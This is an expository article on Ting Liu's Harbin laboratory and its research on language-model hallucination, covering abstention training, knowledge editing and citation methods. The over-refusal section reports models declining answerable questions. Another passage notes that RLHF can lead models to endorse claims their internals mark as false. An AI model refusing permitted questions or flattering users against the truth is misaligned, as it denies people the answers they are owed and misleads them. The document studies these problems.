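# Ting Liu's laboratory on hallucination and reliability in large language models

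## The laboratory, the 2023 survey and the papers that followed

A language model hallucinates when it produces fluent output that is false or that the material supplied to it does not support. For example, a chatbot hallucinates if it credits Thomas Edison with the telephone or misreports a document the user has pasted in. In 2023 eleven researchers, eight at Harbin Institute of Technology (HIT) in north-eastern China and three at Huawei, posted a survey of the problem that became a common reference for the field. The journal version, *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024), by Huang, Yu and colleagues, lists Ting Liu (刘挺) as the last author.

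Ting Liu received his doctorate from Harbin Institute of Technology (HIT) in 1998, according to *Ting Liu 0001*, his entry in the computer-science bibliography dblp. HIT's staff list describes him as a professor working on natural language processing and social computing, and as a vice president of the university. He works at its Research Center for Social Computing and Information Retrieval (SCIR), which the same list says is directed by Bing Qin, who co-wrote the survey and many of the papers that followed. "Liu's laboratory" here means this centre, where he also supervises doctoral students. The university's page *Research Center for Social Computing and Interactive Robotics* (2021), which uses both of the centre's names, lists seven faculty members and about 500 papers "in recent years". One version of the centre's members' page, HIT-SCIR's *成员信息*, lists eight research groups, including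 one called 可信生成, "trustworthy generation", with the initials TG. Another version of *成员信息* uses the same initials for 文本生成, "text generation".

### How a language model produces text

A large language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. From the text so far it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

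P(next token = i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, a setting the operator chooses. Software draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If three candidate tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9% at T = 1. At T = 2 they are about 51%, 31% and 19%, so the least likely token comes up about twice as often. No step in this process checks whether the sentence is true. If "Edison" is the most likely continuation of "The inventor of the telephone was", the model will usually produce "Edison".

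Training sets the scores in three main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. It acquires most of its parametric knowledge at this stage, meaning the facts it can recall from its trained weights without looking anything up. The pre-trained model only continues text, so developers next train it on instructions paired with good responses, which is called supervised fine-tuning. The last stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rank alternative answers, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and the developers adjust the language model until the second model rates its answers highly.

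Several of the Harbin methods in the later papers work by finding particular attention heads and intervening on them. Each layer of the model contains many of these heads, which determine which earlier parts of the input the model draws on. For the current token, a head computes a "query" vector and compares it with a "key" vector for each earlier token. A softmax turns these comparisons into weights, one for each earlier token, and the head passes on the weighted average of the information stored at those positions. A head that puts little weight on a supplied document contributes little of that document to the next word.

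### Factuality and faithfulness

Before chatbots, researchers mostly studied hallucination in systems built for one task, such as summarizing an article, where they could check the output against a source text. They called a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicted the source and extrinsic if it added something that could not be verified from the source. The 2021 SCIR survey *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization*, by Yichong Huang, Xiachong Feng, Xiaocheng Feng and Bing Qin, covered summaries that distort an article's facts or invent new ones.

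A general assistant often has no source text. When asked about Edison, it answers from its weights, and readers can check the answer only against facts about the world. Huang and colleagues therefore replaced the old pair of categories with a new one. Factuality hallucination is output that conflicts with facts about the world or makes them up. Their example of a made-up fact is the claim that building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed. Faithfulness hallucination is output that departs from the user's instructions or the supplied text, or that contradicts itself. One of their examples is a summary that places the source of the Nile in the mountain ranges of central Africa, when the original passage places it in the Great Lakes region.

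Both categories have subdivisions. In a factuality hallucination, a model may name the wrong entity, assert the wrong relation between real entities, state something nobody can verify, or present a contested judgement as consensus. In a faithfulness hallucination, it may answer "What is the capital of France?" when the user asked for a Spanish translation of the question, or correctly reduce 2x + 3 = 11 to 2x = 8 and then conclude that x = 3.

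The two categories can conflict. If a retrieved document contains an error, a model that repeats it is faithful to the document but factually wrong, and correcting the error without saying so would make the model unfaithful. A method that makes a model stick to its documents therefore improves factual accuracy only to the extent that the documents are accurate.

### Where the errors come from

Huang and colleagues sort the causes of hallucination by whether they arise from data, training or inference. In the data category, pre-training text repeats popular mistakes, which the model then repeats. The text also contains associations that the model carries into its answers. For example, a model summarizing a news item about a "Dr. Kim" might add, without evidence, that Dr. Kim is from South Korea.

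The survey also describes a "knowledge boundary" between questions a model can answer from its parametric knowledge and those it cannot, and this idea is more important for the later work. The survey traces the boundary to three kinds of gap. Some facts are too rare in the training text for the model to memorize. In the survey's example, a model attributes the inherited disease phenylketonuria to the haemoglobin gene, when the cause is mutations in a gene called PAH. Other facts postdate the training, and some are in copyrighted or proprietary text that developers may not lawfully use. A model tends to answer questions beyond the boundary anyway.

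Fine-tuning can make this worse because the human annotators who write the example answers may include facts that the model never learned in pre-training. Training then rewards the model for stating things it has no basis for. Huang and colleagues cite experiments by Gekhman and co-workers, who found that models struggle to learn new facts this way and hallucinate more as they learn them. Of the survey's explanations, this mismatch between the training answers and the model's knowledge mattered most for the later papers. Conventional fine-tuning also demands a full answer to every question, so the model gets no practice at declining. RLHF adds to the problem because human raters, and the preference models trained on their judgements, show some bias towards agreeable answers over true ones. A model can end up endorsing a claim that its own internal activations indicate is false.

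During inference, when the model is in use, a model draws each token from a probability distribution, and a higher temperature makes improbable tokens more likely. Models also attend too much to what they have just written and too little to the original context. An early wrong token can then lead to more wrong tokens, an effect that Huang and colleagues compare to a snowball.

This catalogue is broad, and most of it rests on other people's experiments. It lists plausible contributors without measuring how much each contributes, so a developer cannot use it to decide which to fix first. Huang and colleagues warn that retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system fetches documents and gives them to the model along with the question, has limits and can itself produce hallucinations. For future research, they single out knowledge boundaries and vision-language models, which take images as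 well as text.

### What counts as a hallucination

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) challenge this way of sorting errors. They argue that most research on hallucination lumps together failures that behave differently. Taxonomies like the factuality–faithfulness split classify an error by what it contradicts, while Kim and colleagues ask whether the model was confident and whether rewording the question fixes the answer.

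The researchers use "hallucination" only for confident mistakes. A test may mark "I don't know" as wrong, but it shows the reader that the model is unsure, so they label it "expressed uncertainty". They sort the remaining errors by asking the question again with different wording, instructions and sampling settings, without adding hints. If any attempt yields the right answer, the model had access to the fact, and the error is a "semantic illusion". If every attempt yields a confident wrong answer, the error is a "confabulation", and the model probably needs outside information or retraining. In experiments with up to 30 paraphrases per question, the labels stabilized after about ten.

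Results changed when Kim and colleagues applied this distinction in re-testing 14 published methods on two language models. Hallucination correction methods worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations. Detection methods gave their highest scores to expressed uncertainty, the category that least needs detecting. An audit of papers with "hallucination" in the title at five leading conferences from 2021 to 2025 found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. When Kim and colleagues surveyed 24 of the first authors, 23 said researchers should keep hallucination and uncertainty apart, but only four said their own work had done so.

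The point about scoring is more pressing for the Harbin papers. A benchmark that counts every "I don't know" as an error penalizes a model for learning to abstain, and two methods with the same error rate may differ considerably in how often they mislead people. The idea of a knowledge boundary also becomes less clear, because a model that gets phenylketonuria wrong in one phrasing and right in another can't be classed simply as knowing or not knowing the answer.

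Their scheme can also misclassify lucky guesses as semantic illusions, because one correct answer in any number of attempts is enough to move an error out of the confabulation category. A model picking at random among four plausible answers, one of them correct, would be right at least once in ten independent tries about 94% of the time. For the median semantic illusion in their data, one model answered only 17% of paraphrases correctly and the other only 13%. Kim and colleagues accept that more rewordings can only shrink the confabulation category, so they treat its size as an upper bound on how often the model cannot reach the correct answer.

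More oddly, the formal definition counts a question the model always gets wrong as expressed uncertainty if the model admits doubt on a single variant, even when it answered the original question with full confidence and misled the user. The test also needs a known correct answer, so it is of little use for judging a summary that misplaces the source of the Nile. The definition is better used as a second axis alongside the survey's categories than as a replacement for them.

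### The later papers and their authors

The follow-up papers match the gaps in the survey fairly closely. SEAL trains a model to abstain where fine-tuning would otherwise push it to answer beyond its knowledge. OnceEdit corrects outdated or wrong facts in several models at once, and a paper on knowledge deficiencies tries to find and supply what a model doesn't know. Another group tuned models on a structured medical knowledge base to improve their handling of specialist facts. RU22Fact concerns evidence for checking claims about the Russia–Ukraine war. FRONT and START teach models to cite sources, and RHIO aims to keep answers consistent with the supplied documents. In work on images, MMHalSnowball studies how one false description misleads the model in later turns, while CAI and CLAIM try to stop models from mentioning objects that are not in the picture.

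| Paper | Year | Problem | Is Liu an author? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RU22Fact | 2024 | Evidence for fact-checking in several languages | Yes |
| Knowledge-deficiency paper | 2024 (preprint) | Finding and filling gaps in a model's knowledge | Yes |
| FRONT | 2024 | Citations tied to specific passages | No |
| START | 2024 | Learning to cite through self-improvement | No |
| MMHalSnowball | 2024 | Errors about images that carry over into later answers | No |
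| Medical knowledge-tuning | 2025 | Trustworthy medical answers in Chinese | Yes |
| SEAL | 2025 | Abstention under knowledge misalignment | Yes |
| OnceEdit | 2025 | One correction for many models | Yes |
| CAI | 2025 (preprint) | Object hallucination | Yes |
| RHIO | 2025 | Contextual faithfulness | No |
| CLAIM | 2025 | Object hallucination across languages | No |

Liu's dblp publication list also does not include FCCT or CAST, two further papers on images. However, its newest preprints date from November 2025, so any later ones would be missing.

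The record gives little support here for treating the last-named author as the senior figure, as readers of computer-science papers often do. The survey's corresponding author, who answers for the paper to editors and readers, is Xiaocheng Feng, an HIT professor whose fields include text generation. Feng also co-wrote SEAL, OnceEdit and CAI. Qin is the last author on those three papers and on RU22Fact. The six papers with Liu's name come from at least three teams: one around Feng, one around Xiao Ding (RU22Fact and the knowledge-deficiency paper) and one around Haochun Wang and Sendong Zhao (the medical work). Only Liu and Qin appear on all six.

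The dblp list has sixteen conference papers by Liu for 2025 alone, on subjects ranging from molecules to rumours on social media. With so many papers, his name on one shows that he took part and accepts some responsibility, but not whether he proposed the idea, paid for the computers or read the final draft. He could still have influenced FRONT and CLAIM, although neither lists him as an author. The recurring names are firmer evidence that Lei Huang, first author of both the survey and SEAL, carried the subject from the survey into the methods, along with Weitao Ma, Weihong Zhong and Feng.

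Liu seems to have given no public talk or interview about hallucination. His keynote that HIT-SCIR publicized in January 2026 was at a forum on computational social science. Readers have to infer his view from papers he co-authored, which treat hallucination as a reliability problem. The survey's abstract refers to "significant concerns over the reliability of LLMs" in real information-retrieval systems, and its introduction says misleading output could "spread false beliefs, or even cause harm". The medical paper's title includes "Trustworthy Response Generation".

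Liu's colleagues 黎 (Li) and 顾 (Gu) express similar views in a Chinese-language article for SCIR, calling hallucination one of the most prominent failures of large models. They add that reliability, interpretability and safety have not kept pace with the technology, which limits its use in medicine, finance and government. Feng supervised the article, and Liu is not listed as an author.

### Liu's papers in 2026

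The ACL Anthology's page *Ting Liu* lists eleven papers by Liu at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, none of them mainly about hallucination. They cover causal reasoning, the safety of AI agents, the detection of social-media bots, memory use and code generation. Feng co-wrote only one, on compressing what a model stores while it reads a long text.

*Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (Sun, Kan and colleagues, 2026) is the paper closest to the survey's concerns. It introduces a benchmark that puts several types of bias into each test item, whereas earlier benchmarks injected one. Existing models and debiasing methods both did poorly on it, although models have become more robust to each simple bias alone.

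Two other papers are indirectly related to the subject. *MDC-Bench* (2026), by Wang, Yan and colleagues, introduces causal questions across seven disciplines because models can often answer the usual ones by matching remembered facts, without understanding cause and effect. A correct answer to one of the usual questions is therefore weak evidence that the model could defend it. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, examines agents that store records of past tasks and reuse them. Even records from harmless tasks made the agents less safe in high-risk situations, because they reinforced the agents' tendency to act rather than refuse. Adding records of refusals reduced this effect but also led the agents to refuse requests they should have accepted.

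## Teaching a model where its knowledge ends, and correcting what it knows

A model's knowledge boundary is the limit of what it can answer from memory. Researchers estimate it by asking the model questions, because they cannot read it from the model's weights. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) uses the simplest version of this method, which counts a question as known if the model answers it correctly before the extra training begins, and as unknown if the model answers it wrongly.

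Asking a model the same question several times shows more precisely what it knows. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) asked each question six times. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, was right every time on 66% of the questions in the TriviaQA trivia set, wrong every time on 31%, and inconsistent on only 3%. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026), by researchers at Naver Cloud, Seoul National University and KAIST, reports mixed results more often. The researchers changed the sample questions in the prompt before each of five attempts, and an even smaller Llama model gave both right and wrong answers to 40% of the questions in a general set and 45% in a science set. The two teams also used different questions and grading, so the changing prompts may not explain the whole difference.

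### How fine-tuning can teach a model to guess

In *Alleviating Hallucinations from Knowledge Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025) use "knowledge misalignment" for the mismatch between training answers and what a model knows. They illustrate it with two training questions of the same form. The first asks for Barack Obama's occupation, which the model can recall. The second asks for the occupation of Javier Alva Orlandini, a Peruvian politician the model does not know, and training still rewards it for naming one. In their illustration, the model later describes Bob Dylan as an Australian journalist, although it was pre-trained on text describing him as an American singer-songwriter.

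*PRISM* (Xu, Zheng and Song, 2026) also cites a finding by Ghosal and co-workers that fine-tuning on poorly stored facts can suppress the cues that tie an answer to its particular subject. The model then gives a generic, plausible answer even when it has stored the right one.

### SEAL's training loss

Huang and colleagues' remedy, which Liu co-wrote, is SEAL, short for selective abstention learning. Ordinary fine-tuning minimizes this loss:

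L = −Σ_t log p(y_t)

Here y_t is the t-th token of the reference answer, and p(y_t) is the probability the model assigns to it given the question and the earlier tokens. The loss is lowest when every reference token has a probability of 1, whether or not the model had already learned the fact.

SEAL adds a token called REJ, for "reject", to the vocabulary. At each position, the training software compares the probability of the reference token with that of the model's favourite token:

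α_t = τ × (1 − p(y_t) / max_w p(w))

If the reference token is the favourite, α is 0. The further it trails, the closer α comes to τ, a ceiling that Huang and colleagues set at 0.5. The training target then gives the reference token a share of 1 − α and REJ a share of α:

L_nll = −Σ_t [(1 − α_t) log p(y_t) + α_t log p(REJ)]

A model could exploit this loss by predicting REJ too freely, so a second term penalizes REJ wherever the model can predict the token correctly:

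L_reg = −Σ_t I_correct × log(1 − p(REJ))

I_correct is 1 at those positions and 0 elsewhere. The total loss is the sum of L_nll and L_reg.

Suppose a model has reached the words "Javier Alva Orlandini was a Peruvian" and favours "footballer" as the next word. With invented probabilities, α = 0.5 × (1 − 0.10/0.40) = 0.375.

| Next token | Model's probability | Ordinary target | SEAL target |
|---|---|---|---|
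| footballer | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| politician | 10% | 100% | 62.5% |
| REJ | 2% | 0% | 37.5% |

Each training step pushes a token's score up or down in proportion to the gap between its target and its current probability. Ordinary training pushes "politician" up with a strength of 0.90, while SEAL pushes it up with a strength of 0.525 and also pushes up REJ with a strength of 0.355. Over thousands of examples, the model learns to raise REJ's probability where its guess is likely to be wrong. For Obama, "politician" would already be the most probable token, so α would be 0 and SEAL would train the model almost as usual.

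The formula does not stop the model from memorizing an unfamiliar fact. α shrinks as the probability of "politician" approaches that of "footballer", and once "politician" is more probable, its target returns to 100%. SEAL therefore seems to depend on short training, and Huang and colleagues ran three passes through the data. Wording also affects α. If the model would have written "served as" where the reference has "was", REJ gains probability even though no fact is in doubt.

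### SEAL's decoding rule

When the model answers a question, SEAL uses beam search, which keeps several partial answers alive and extends the best of them. It scores each candidate answer y as follows:

score(y) = log p(y) − λ × (1/|y|) × Σ_t log[1 / (1 − p(REJ))]

|y| is the answer's length in tokens, and λ, set at 1, is the strength of the penalty. Take two one-word continuations. The first has a probability of 30%, but REJ stands at 50% beside it, so its score is −1.20 − 0.69 = −1.89. The second has a probability of only 20%, with REJ at 5%, and scores −1.61 − 0.05 = −1.66. Ordinary decoding would choose the first and SEAL chooses the second.

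In *Learning with Rejection for Abstractive Text Summarization*, Cao, Dong and colleagues (2022) had used the same two ideas to keep summaries factual. They trained a model to reject doubtful tokens, then applied a penalty based on the rejection probability when it generated summaries. Huang and colleagues applied both ideas to facts in fine-tuning data.

SEAL never declines a question in the main experiments. The software keeps REJ out of the output and uses REJ's probability only to choose between answers.

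### What the SEAL experiments found

Huang and colleagues built their training data from Wikipedia, with 10,000 short questions and 2,000 that call for a long answer. In both sets, 40% of the examples were unfamiliar. A short question counted as unfamiliar if Llama-3-8B had answered it wrongly, and a long-answer question did if its subject's Wikipedia page had fewer than 100 views a month, a rough stand-in for what a model knows.

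They trained Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Mistral-Nemo-12B and compared SEAL with four alternatives. One was ordinary fine-tuning. POPULAR trains only on familiar examples, FLAME trains a model on answers it generated itself, and FactTune trains it to prefer its more accurate answers. These are the results for Llama-3-8B:

| Version | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | SimpleQA | Biography | LongFact |
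|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 67.0 | 37.3 | 33.2 | 9.2 | 33.1 | 68.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 64.1 | 35.7 | 32.3 | 8.7 | 25.0 | 64.5 |
| POPULAR | 65.4 | 38.3 | 35.8 | 9.4 | 28.2 | 63.1 |
| FLAME | 53.9 | 25.9 | 24.7 | 6.0 | 27.5 | 59.8 |
| FactTune | 63.9 | 36.4 | 34.2 | 8.8 | 26.2 | 60.5 |
| SEAL | 66.5 | 39.5 | 39.0 | 9.5 | 29.8 | 67.2 |

The first four columns give the percentage of short questions answered correctly. The Biography score is the percentage of a life story's individual claims that Wikipedia supports, and the LongFact score combines the share of an answer's claims that are true with the number of true claims it contains. SEAL beat all four alternatives on all six datasets with all three models. Its scores were on average 8.6% higher than those of ordinary fine-tuning on short answers and 10.8% higher on long ones.

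All three SEAL models scored below their untuned versions on both long-answer datasets, and the Mistral-Nemo version also did so on the four short-answer datasets. Fine-tuning made these models less accurate, and SEAL reversed part of the loss. POPULAR's results suggest that unfamiliar facts are only part of the cause, because Llama's Biography score fell from 33.1 to 28.2 even when it was trained only on popular subjects.

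The alternatives all used greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step, while SEAL used its beam search. When Huang and colleagues ran the SEAL-trained Llama with greedy decoding, it scored 36.9 on Natural Questions and 27.4 on Biography, below POPULAR on both. Much of SEAL's lead on those sets therefore comes from the decoding stage, and some of that may be due to the wider search rather than the REJ penalty.

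Other ablations, in which the researchers removed or altered one part at a time, support the main design choices. Llama's average on the four short-answer sets was 38.6% with τ at 0.5 but 34.6% with τ at 0.9, slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning. Dropping the term that discourages needless rejection lowered the average to 37.4%. On 500 PopQA questions, REJ had a probability below 0.1 for 75% of the known ones and was among the three most likely tokens for 78% of the unknown ones. SEAL did not harm the models' ability to follow instructions on two standard tests.

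In a separate test, Huang and colleagues let the model produce the REJ token. When it did, the software discarded the unfinished answer and had the model reply that it was not sure. SEAL answered more known questions correctly and declined more unknown ones than R-Tuning, an earlier method that trains a model to express doubt on questions it got wrong. Raising τ made SEAL decline more unknown questions but answer fewer known ones correctly.

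Huang and colleagues state narrower limits than these. They tried only one formula for uncertainty, the ratio inside α, and only one kind of search, and they note that beam search makes answering take more computation.

### Comparisons by other teams

Another approach is to remove unfamiliar material before training. NOVA, by Si and co-workers, has the model answer each training prompt ten times, checks how far the answers agree, tests whether the reference answer matches the most common one, and keeps the examples that look familiar. At Tencent, Xu and colleagues tested SEAL and NOVA against their own method, PRISM. PRISM scores the factual claims in the training answers for risk and lowers the model's confidence only on tokens in risky claims, so it avoids reacting to mere differences in wording.

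| Average factual score | Ordinary fine-tuning | SEAL | NOVA | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 74.0 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.0 | 75.0 | 74.9 | 75.7 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 71.5 | 71.4 | 67.2 | 72.9 |

SEAL clearly beat ordinary fine-tuning on only one of the three models, and NOVA scored more than four points below ordinary fine-tuning on Llama. The test was a poor match for SEAL's purpose. Xu and colleagues gave the models five retrieved passages with each PopQA and TriviaQA question, so the scores depend on reading as well as recall. They also left out SEAL's beam search so that every method used the same search. Even so, the result suggests that SEAL's gains may not carry over to general chat data, which Xu and colleagues used for training.

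*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* provides a second comparison, between SEAL and knowledge-weighted fine-tuning, the paper's own method. Knowledge-weighted fine-tuning samples five answers to each training question and gives more weight to questions the model usually gets right. When all five answers are wrong, it adds an "I don't know" token after the reference answer. SEAL's accuracy was the same or up to two points lower on three datasets like the training data, and about four points lower on two unlike it.

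The scoring in this comparison put SEAL at a disadvantage because any SEAL response containing the refusal token counted as wrong, while the rival method could give the right answer, add "I don't know" and still get credit. SEAL scored higher on three of the five datasets on a combined measure that rewards doubt about wrong answers and penalizes doubt about right ones. The researchers put little weight on this result because, for SEAL, the measure mostly tracks plain accuracy.

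### Finding gaps and correcting facts

Because a model that recognizes a gap in its knowledge still lacks the missing facts, Liu also co-wrote two papers on supplying those facts or correcting wrong ones. This is an alternative to retrieving documents for every question.

Xiong, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnosing and Remedying Knowledge Deficiencies in LLMs via Label-free Curricular Meaningful Learning*, look for gaps without knowing the right answers. Their system, LaMer, takes a multiple-choice question and retrieves four related facts from a database of general statements, such as "Trees remove carbon dioxide from the atmosphere". It records the model's probabilities for the options without a given fact (P) and with it (Q), and measures the shift by relative entropy:

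RE = Σ_i P_i × (log P_i − log Q_i)

If a fact shifts the model's probabilities for two options from 50–50 to 90–10, RE is about 0.51. LaMer treats any value of 0.1 or more as a sign that the model lacks the fact or cannot apply it. ChatGPT then writes one to four training examples per gap, with more for larger shifts, and LaMer trains the model on them in order from mild gaps to severe ones.

Across seven sets of reasoning and comprehension tests, LaMer raised Mistral-7B's average from 50.6 to 56.1 and improved three other models by one to three points. Training on randomly chosen facts raised Mistral's average only to 52.5, so the diagnosis helped. On Qwen2-7B, however, LaMer beat random facts by less than a point, and all four models scored slightly lower on a mathematics test.

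RE shows only that a fact influenced the model, not that the model lacked it. A misleading fact also changes the probabilities, and Xiong and colleagues count that as a deficiency too. LaMer also fine-tunes a model on facts it appears not to know, which the SEAL paper warns against. The benchmarks measure reasoning and comprehension, so they do not show whether LaMer's models make up more facts when they answer freely.

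OnceEdit addresses a different case, in which someone already knows which fact is wrong and wants to fix it in several models. Existing editing methods change each model separately. In *One for All* (2025), Ma, Du and colleagues put the corrections into one small "plug-in" model, TinyLlama, and let it influence the larger ones as they write. They fine-tune the small model on the new facts and train a special token in it to estimate whether a question concerns an edit. That estimate, α, sets the mixture at every step:

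combined prediction = α × small model's prediction + (1 − α) × large model's prediction

α should be near 1 for an edited fact and near 0 for anything else. The two models have different vocabularies, so OnceEdit first describes each prediction by its relation to tokens in both vocabularies. It then searches for a matching prediction in the large model's vocabulary. An earlier method started that search from the large model's own prediction, which tended to bring the old fact back. OnceEdit starts from zero and targets only the top-ranked token in the mixture.

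Ma and colleagues applied 1,000 edits from each of two datasets, ZsRE and CounterFact, to three models with six or seven billion parameters. The score averages how often an edit works, survives rewording, and leaves unrelated answers unchanged. OnceEdit scored 0.92 on ZsRE, against 0.82 for the best other method, and 0.72 against 0.66 on CounterFact. It needed one edit, while the other methods needed three.

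OnceEdit is weak at leaving unrelated answers unchanged, scoring only between 0.53 and 0.62 on this measure on CounterFact. Running a second model and a search for every token also adds computation to each answer. CounterFact's edits are deliberately false statements, so the benchmark tests whether an edit changes the model's answers, not whether the edit is true.

### Errors about facts a model knows

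All these methods assume that the main problem is missing or outdated knowledge. Simhi and colleagues looked for errors on questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six. They changed only the surrounding prompt, sometimes to a harmless request for accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B, which had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, switched to the Arctic fox when told to be truthful. Across three models and two question sets, 4% to 14% of known questions produced such an error.

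Depending on the model and the measure of certainty, 9% to 43% of these errors were made with high confidence. Methods that withhold an answer when the model's certainty appears low did well on hallucinations in general but much worse on these high-confidence errors. Classifiers that use the model's internal activations did better on them.

SEAL would probably miss many of them. It trains the model to use the REJ token on cases where the model's top prediction differs from the reference, and well-known facts seldom produce such cases. Huang and colleagues did not test this.

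Errors from missing knowledge were still far more common. On Natural Questions, Llama-3.1-8B had the knowledge to answer 31% of the questions but answered about 11% of those incorrectly under realistic prompts, or roughly 3% of all questions. It got 64% of all questions wrong on every attempt. Simhi and colleagues tested models of up to 27 billion parameters, and the balance between the two kinds of error could be different in a larger model with fewer knowledge gaps.

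### Declining too often

Training a model to say "I don't know" can also make it say so about questions it can answer correctly, a fault called over-refusal. In *What Models Know, How Well They Know It*, a model trained with R-Tuning attached "I don't know" to 50% of its correct answers on a general question set, 75% on a medical one and 44% on a science one. Knowledge-weighted fine-tuning cut these figures to 11%, 22% and 4%. Much of the improvement came from the weighting, since the medical figure rose from 22% to 42% when every question had equal weight. The method requires five extra answers per training question before training can begin. Labels made beforehand can also become outdated, since the model's knowledge changes as it trains.

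Reinforcement learning gives developers more direct control, because they can set a reward for declining to answer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

Commercial models face the same trade-off. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark that draws its questions from a knowledge graph (a database of entities and the relations between them), counts refusals separately from errors. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both described 38.8% of the entities correctly, but Llama hallucinated on 30% and Gemma on 59%, because Llama declined far more often. OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini declined 49.7% of the questions and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 declined 49.4%. Stronger models have since replaced these two 2025 models, so the rates may not hold for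 the leading models of late 2026. The benchmark's designers think that refusing this often seriously limits a model's usefulness, and they recommend that a model that declines also tell the user where to find reliable information.

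## Tying answers to sources

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model answers using documents that a search system has found. The answer can still be wrong, because the search can return irrelevant or mistaken pages, and the model can ignore good pages or combine them badly. In *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization*, Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini how the Russian Blue cat differs from the British Blue, and supplied three passages about the Russian Blue. The model invented the claim that the British Blue has a single coat. It also applied a remark about flaws in show cats, such as yellow eyes, to the British Blue.

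Researchers at SCIR other than Liu worked on FRONT and START, which train a model to cite its sources so that readers can check each statement, and on RHIO, which trains a model to keep to the documents it is given.

### How ALCE scores citations

Both citation methods rely on ALCE, a benchmark that Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. It has three sets of 1,000 questions: ASQA (ambiguous factual questions), QAMPARI (questions whose answer is a list) and ELI5 ("explain like I'm five" questions from Reddit). A system must answer each question and cite passages of about 100 words for each statement.

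A separate model judges whether the passages support the statements. Citation recall is the share of statements that their cited passages, read together, fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that are useful. A citation counts as useful if its statement has full support and the passage either supports the statement alone or is needed alongside the others. The F1 score combines the two:

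F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose an answer has two statements. The first cites passage A, which supports it, and passage B, which adds nothing. The second cites passage C, which does not support it. Recall is 1/2 because one of the two statements is supported. Precision is 1/3 because only one of the three citations, A, is useful. F1 is therefore 40%.

ALCE scores correctness separately from citations, because citation scores are easy to inflate. Gao and colleagues found that a system could get almost perfect citation scores by copying the top search result and citing it, although such answers were too long or left out much of what the question called for. The citation scores also do not measure whether the cited passage is true.

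### FRONT: quotations before the answer

FRONT trains a model to quote supporting passages before it writes anything else. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models*. They built nearly 8,000 training examples from real Google queries. For each query, they retrieved 100 web documents, kept the best five and had ChatGPT write an answer with citations. They discarded uninformative or poorly supported answers, then had ChatGPT extract the passage supporting each statement.

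In the first training stage, the model learns to produce the quotations, each with its document's number, and then the answer. The answer sometimes departs from the quotations, so the second stage uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. Both answers in a pair come after the same quotations. The better one is the ChatGPT answer, and the worse one comes from a small model not trained to cite.

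These are the citation F1 scores for LLaMA-2-7B, with ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) for comparison:

| Version | ASQA | ELI5 | QAMPARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, prompted to cite | 71.2 | 48.2 | 20.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 65.6 | 41.2 | 21.4 |
| FRONT, first stage only | 67.4 | 46.2 | 22.5 |
| FRONT, both stages | 73.6 | 56.9 | 24.8 |

The reported average improvement of 14.21% is relative, equal to about 5.1 points in absolute terms, and matches the gain over ChatGPT. The second stage contributed more than the first on all three datasets.

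Better citations did not make the answers noticeably more correct. On ELI5, FRONT covered 9.2% of the reference claims, against 9.6% for ordinary fine-tuning and 12.5% for ChatGPT. Human annotators found that between 6% and 14% of FRONT's quotations, depending on the dataset, were invented or attached to the wrong document. Software could catch most of these errors by searching the document for the quoted words, which is an advantage of quotations over document numbers alone.

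### START: a model that makes its own examples

FRONT depends on ChatGPT for its training data. START, which Huang, Feng and colleagues (2024) present in *Advancing Large Language Model Attribution through Self-Improving*, has the model generate its own. The model answers a question from memory, splits the answer into single claims and groups them at random. It then writes a fake document containing each group's claims. Because each document is built from a known set of claims, the system can add correct citations to the original answer. It also mixes in irrelevant documents written for other questions, then fine-tunes the model on these examples in a stage called the "warm-up".

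The model then goes through three rounds of a loop. It writes several answers to each question, and the system gives each one a reward:

reward = comprehensiveness / robustness, if the citations support every statement; otherwise 0

Comprehensiveness is the share of the reference answer's claims that the new answer covers. Robustness compares the answer's probability given only the relevant documents with its probability given all the documents, and is close to 1 when the irrelevant ones make little difference. The model is fine-tuned on the highest-scoring answers, then trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which pairs each of these answers with one that is well supported but incomplete, or complete but poorly supported.

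Huang and colleagues tested START on Llama-2-13B, replacing QAMPARI with StrategyQA, a set of questions that need several steps of reasoning. The scores are again citation F1:

| Stage | ASQA | ELI5 | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| After warm-up | 23.5 | 10.0 | 9.5 |
| Round 1 | 72.0 | 48.9 | 46.4 |
| Round 2 | 78.5 | 65.3 | 53.0 |
| Round 3 | 80.0 | 65.6 | 58.2 |
| Best rival method | 74.1 | 54.5 | 43.1 |

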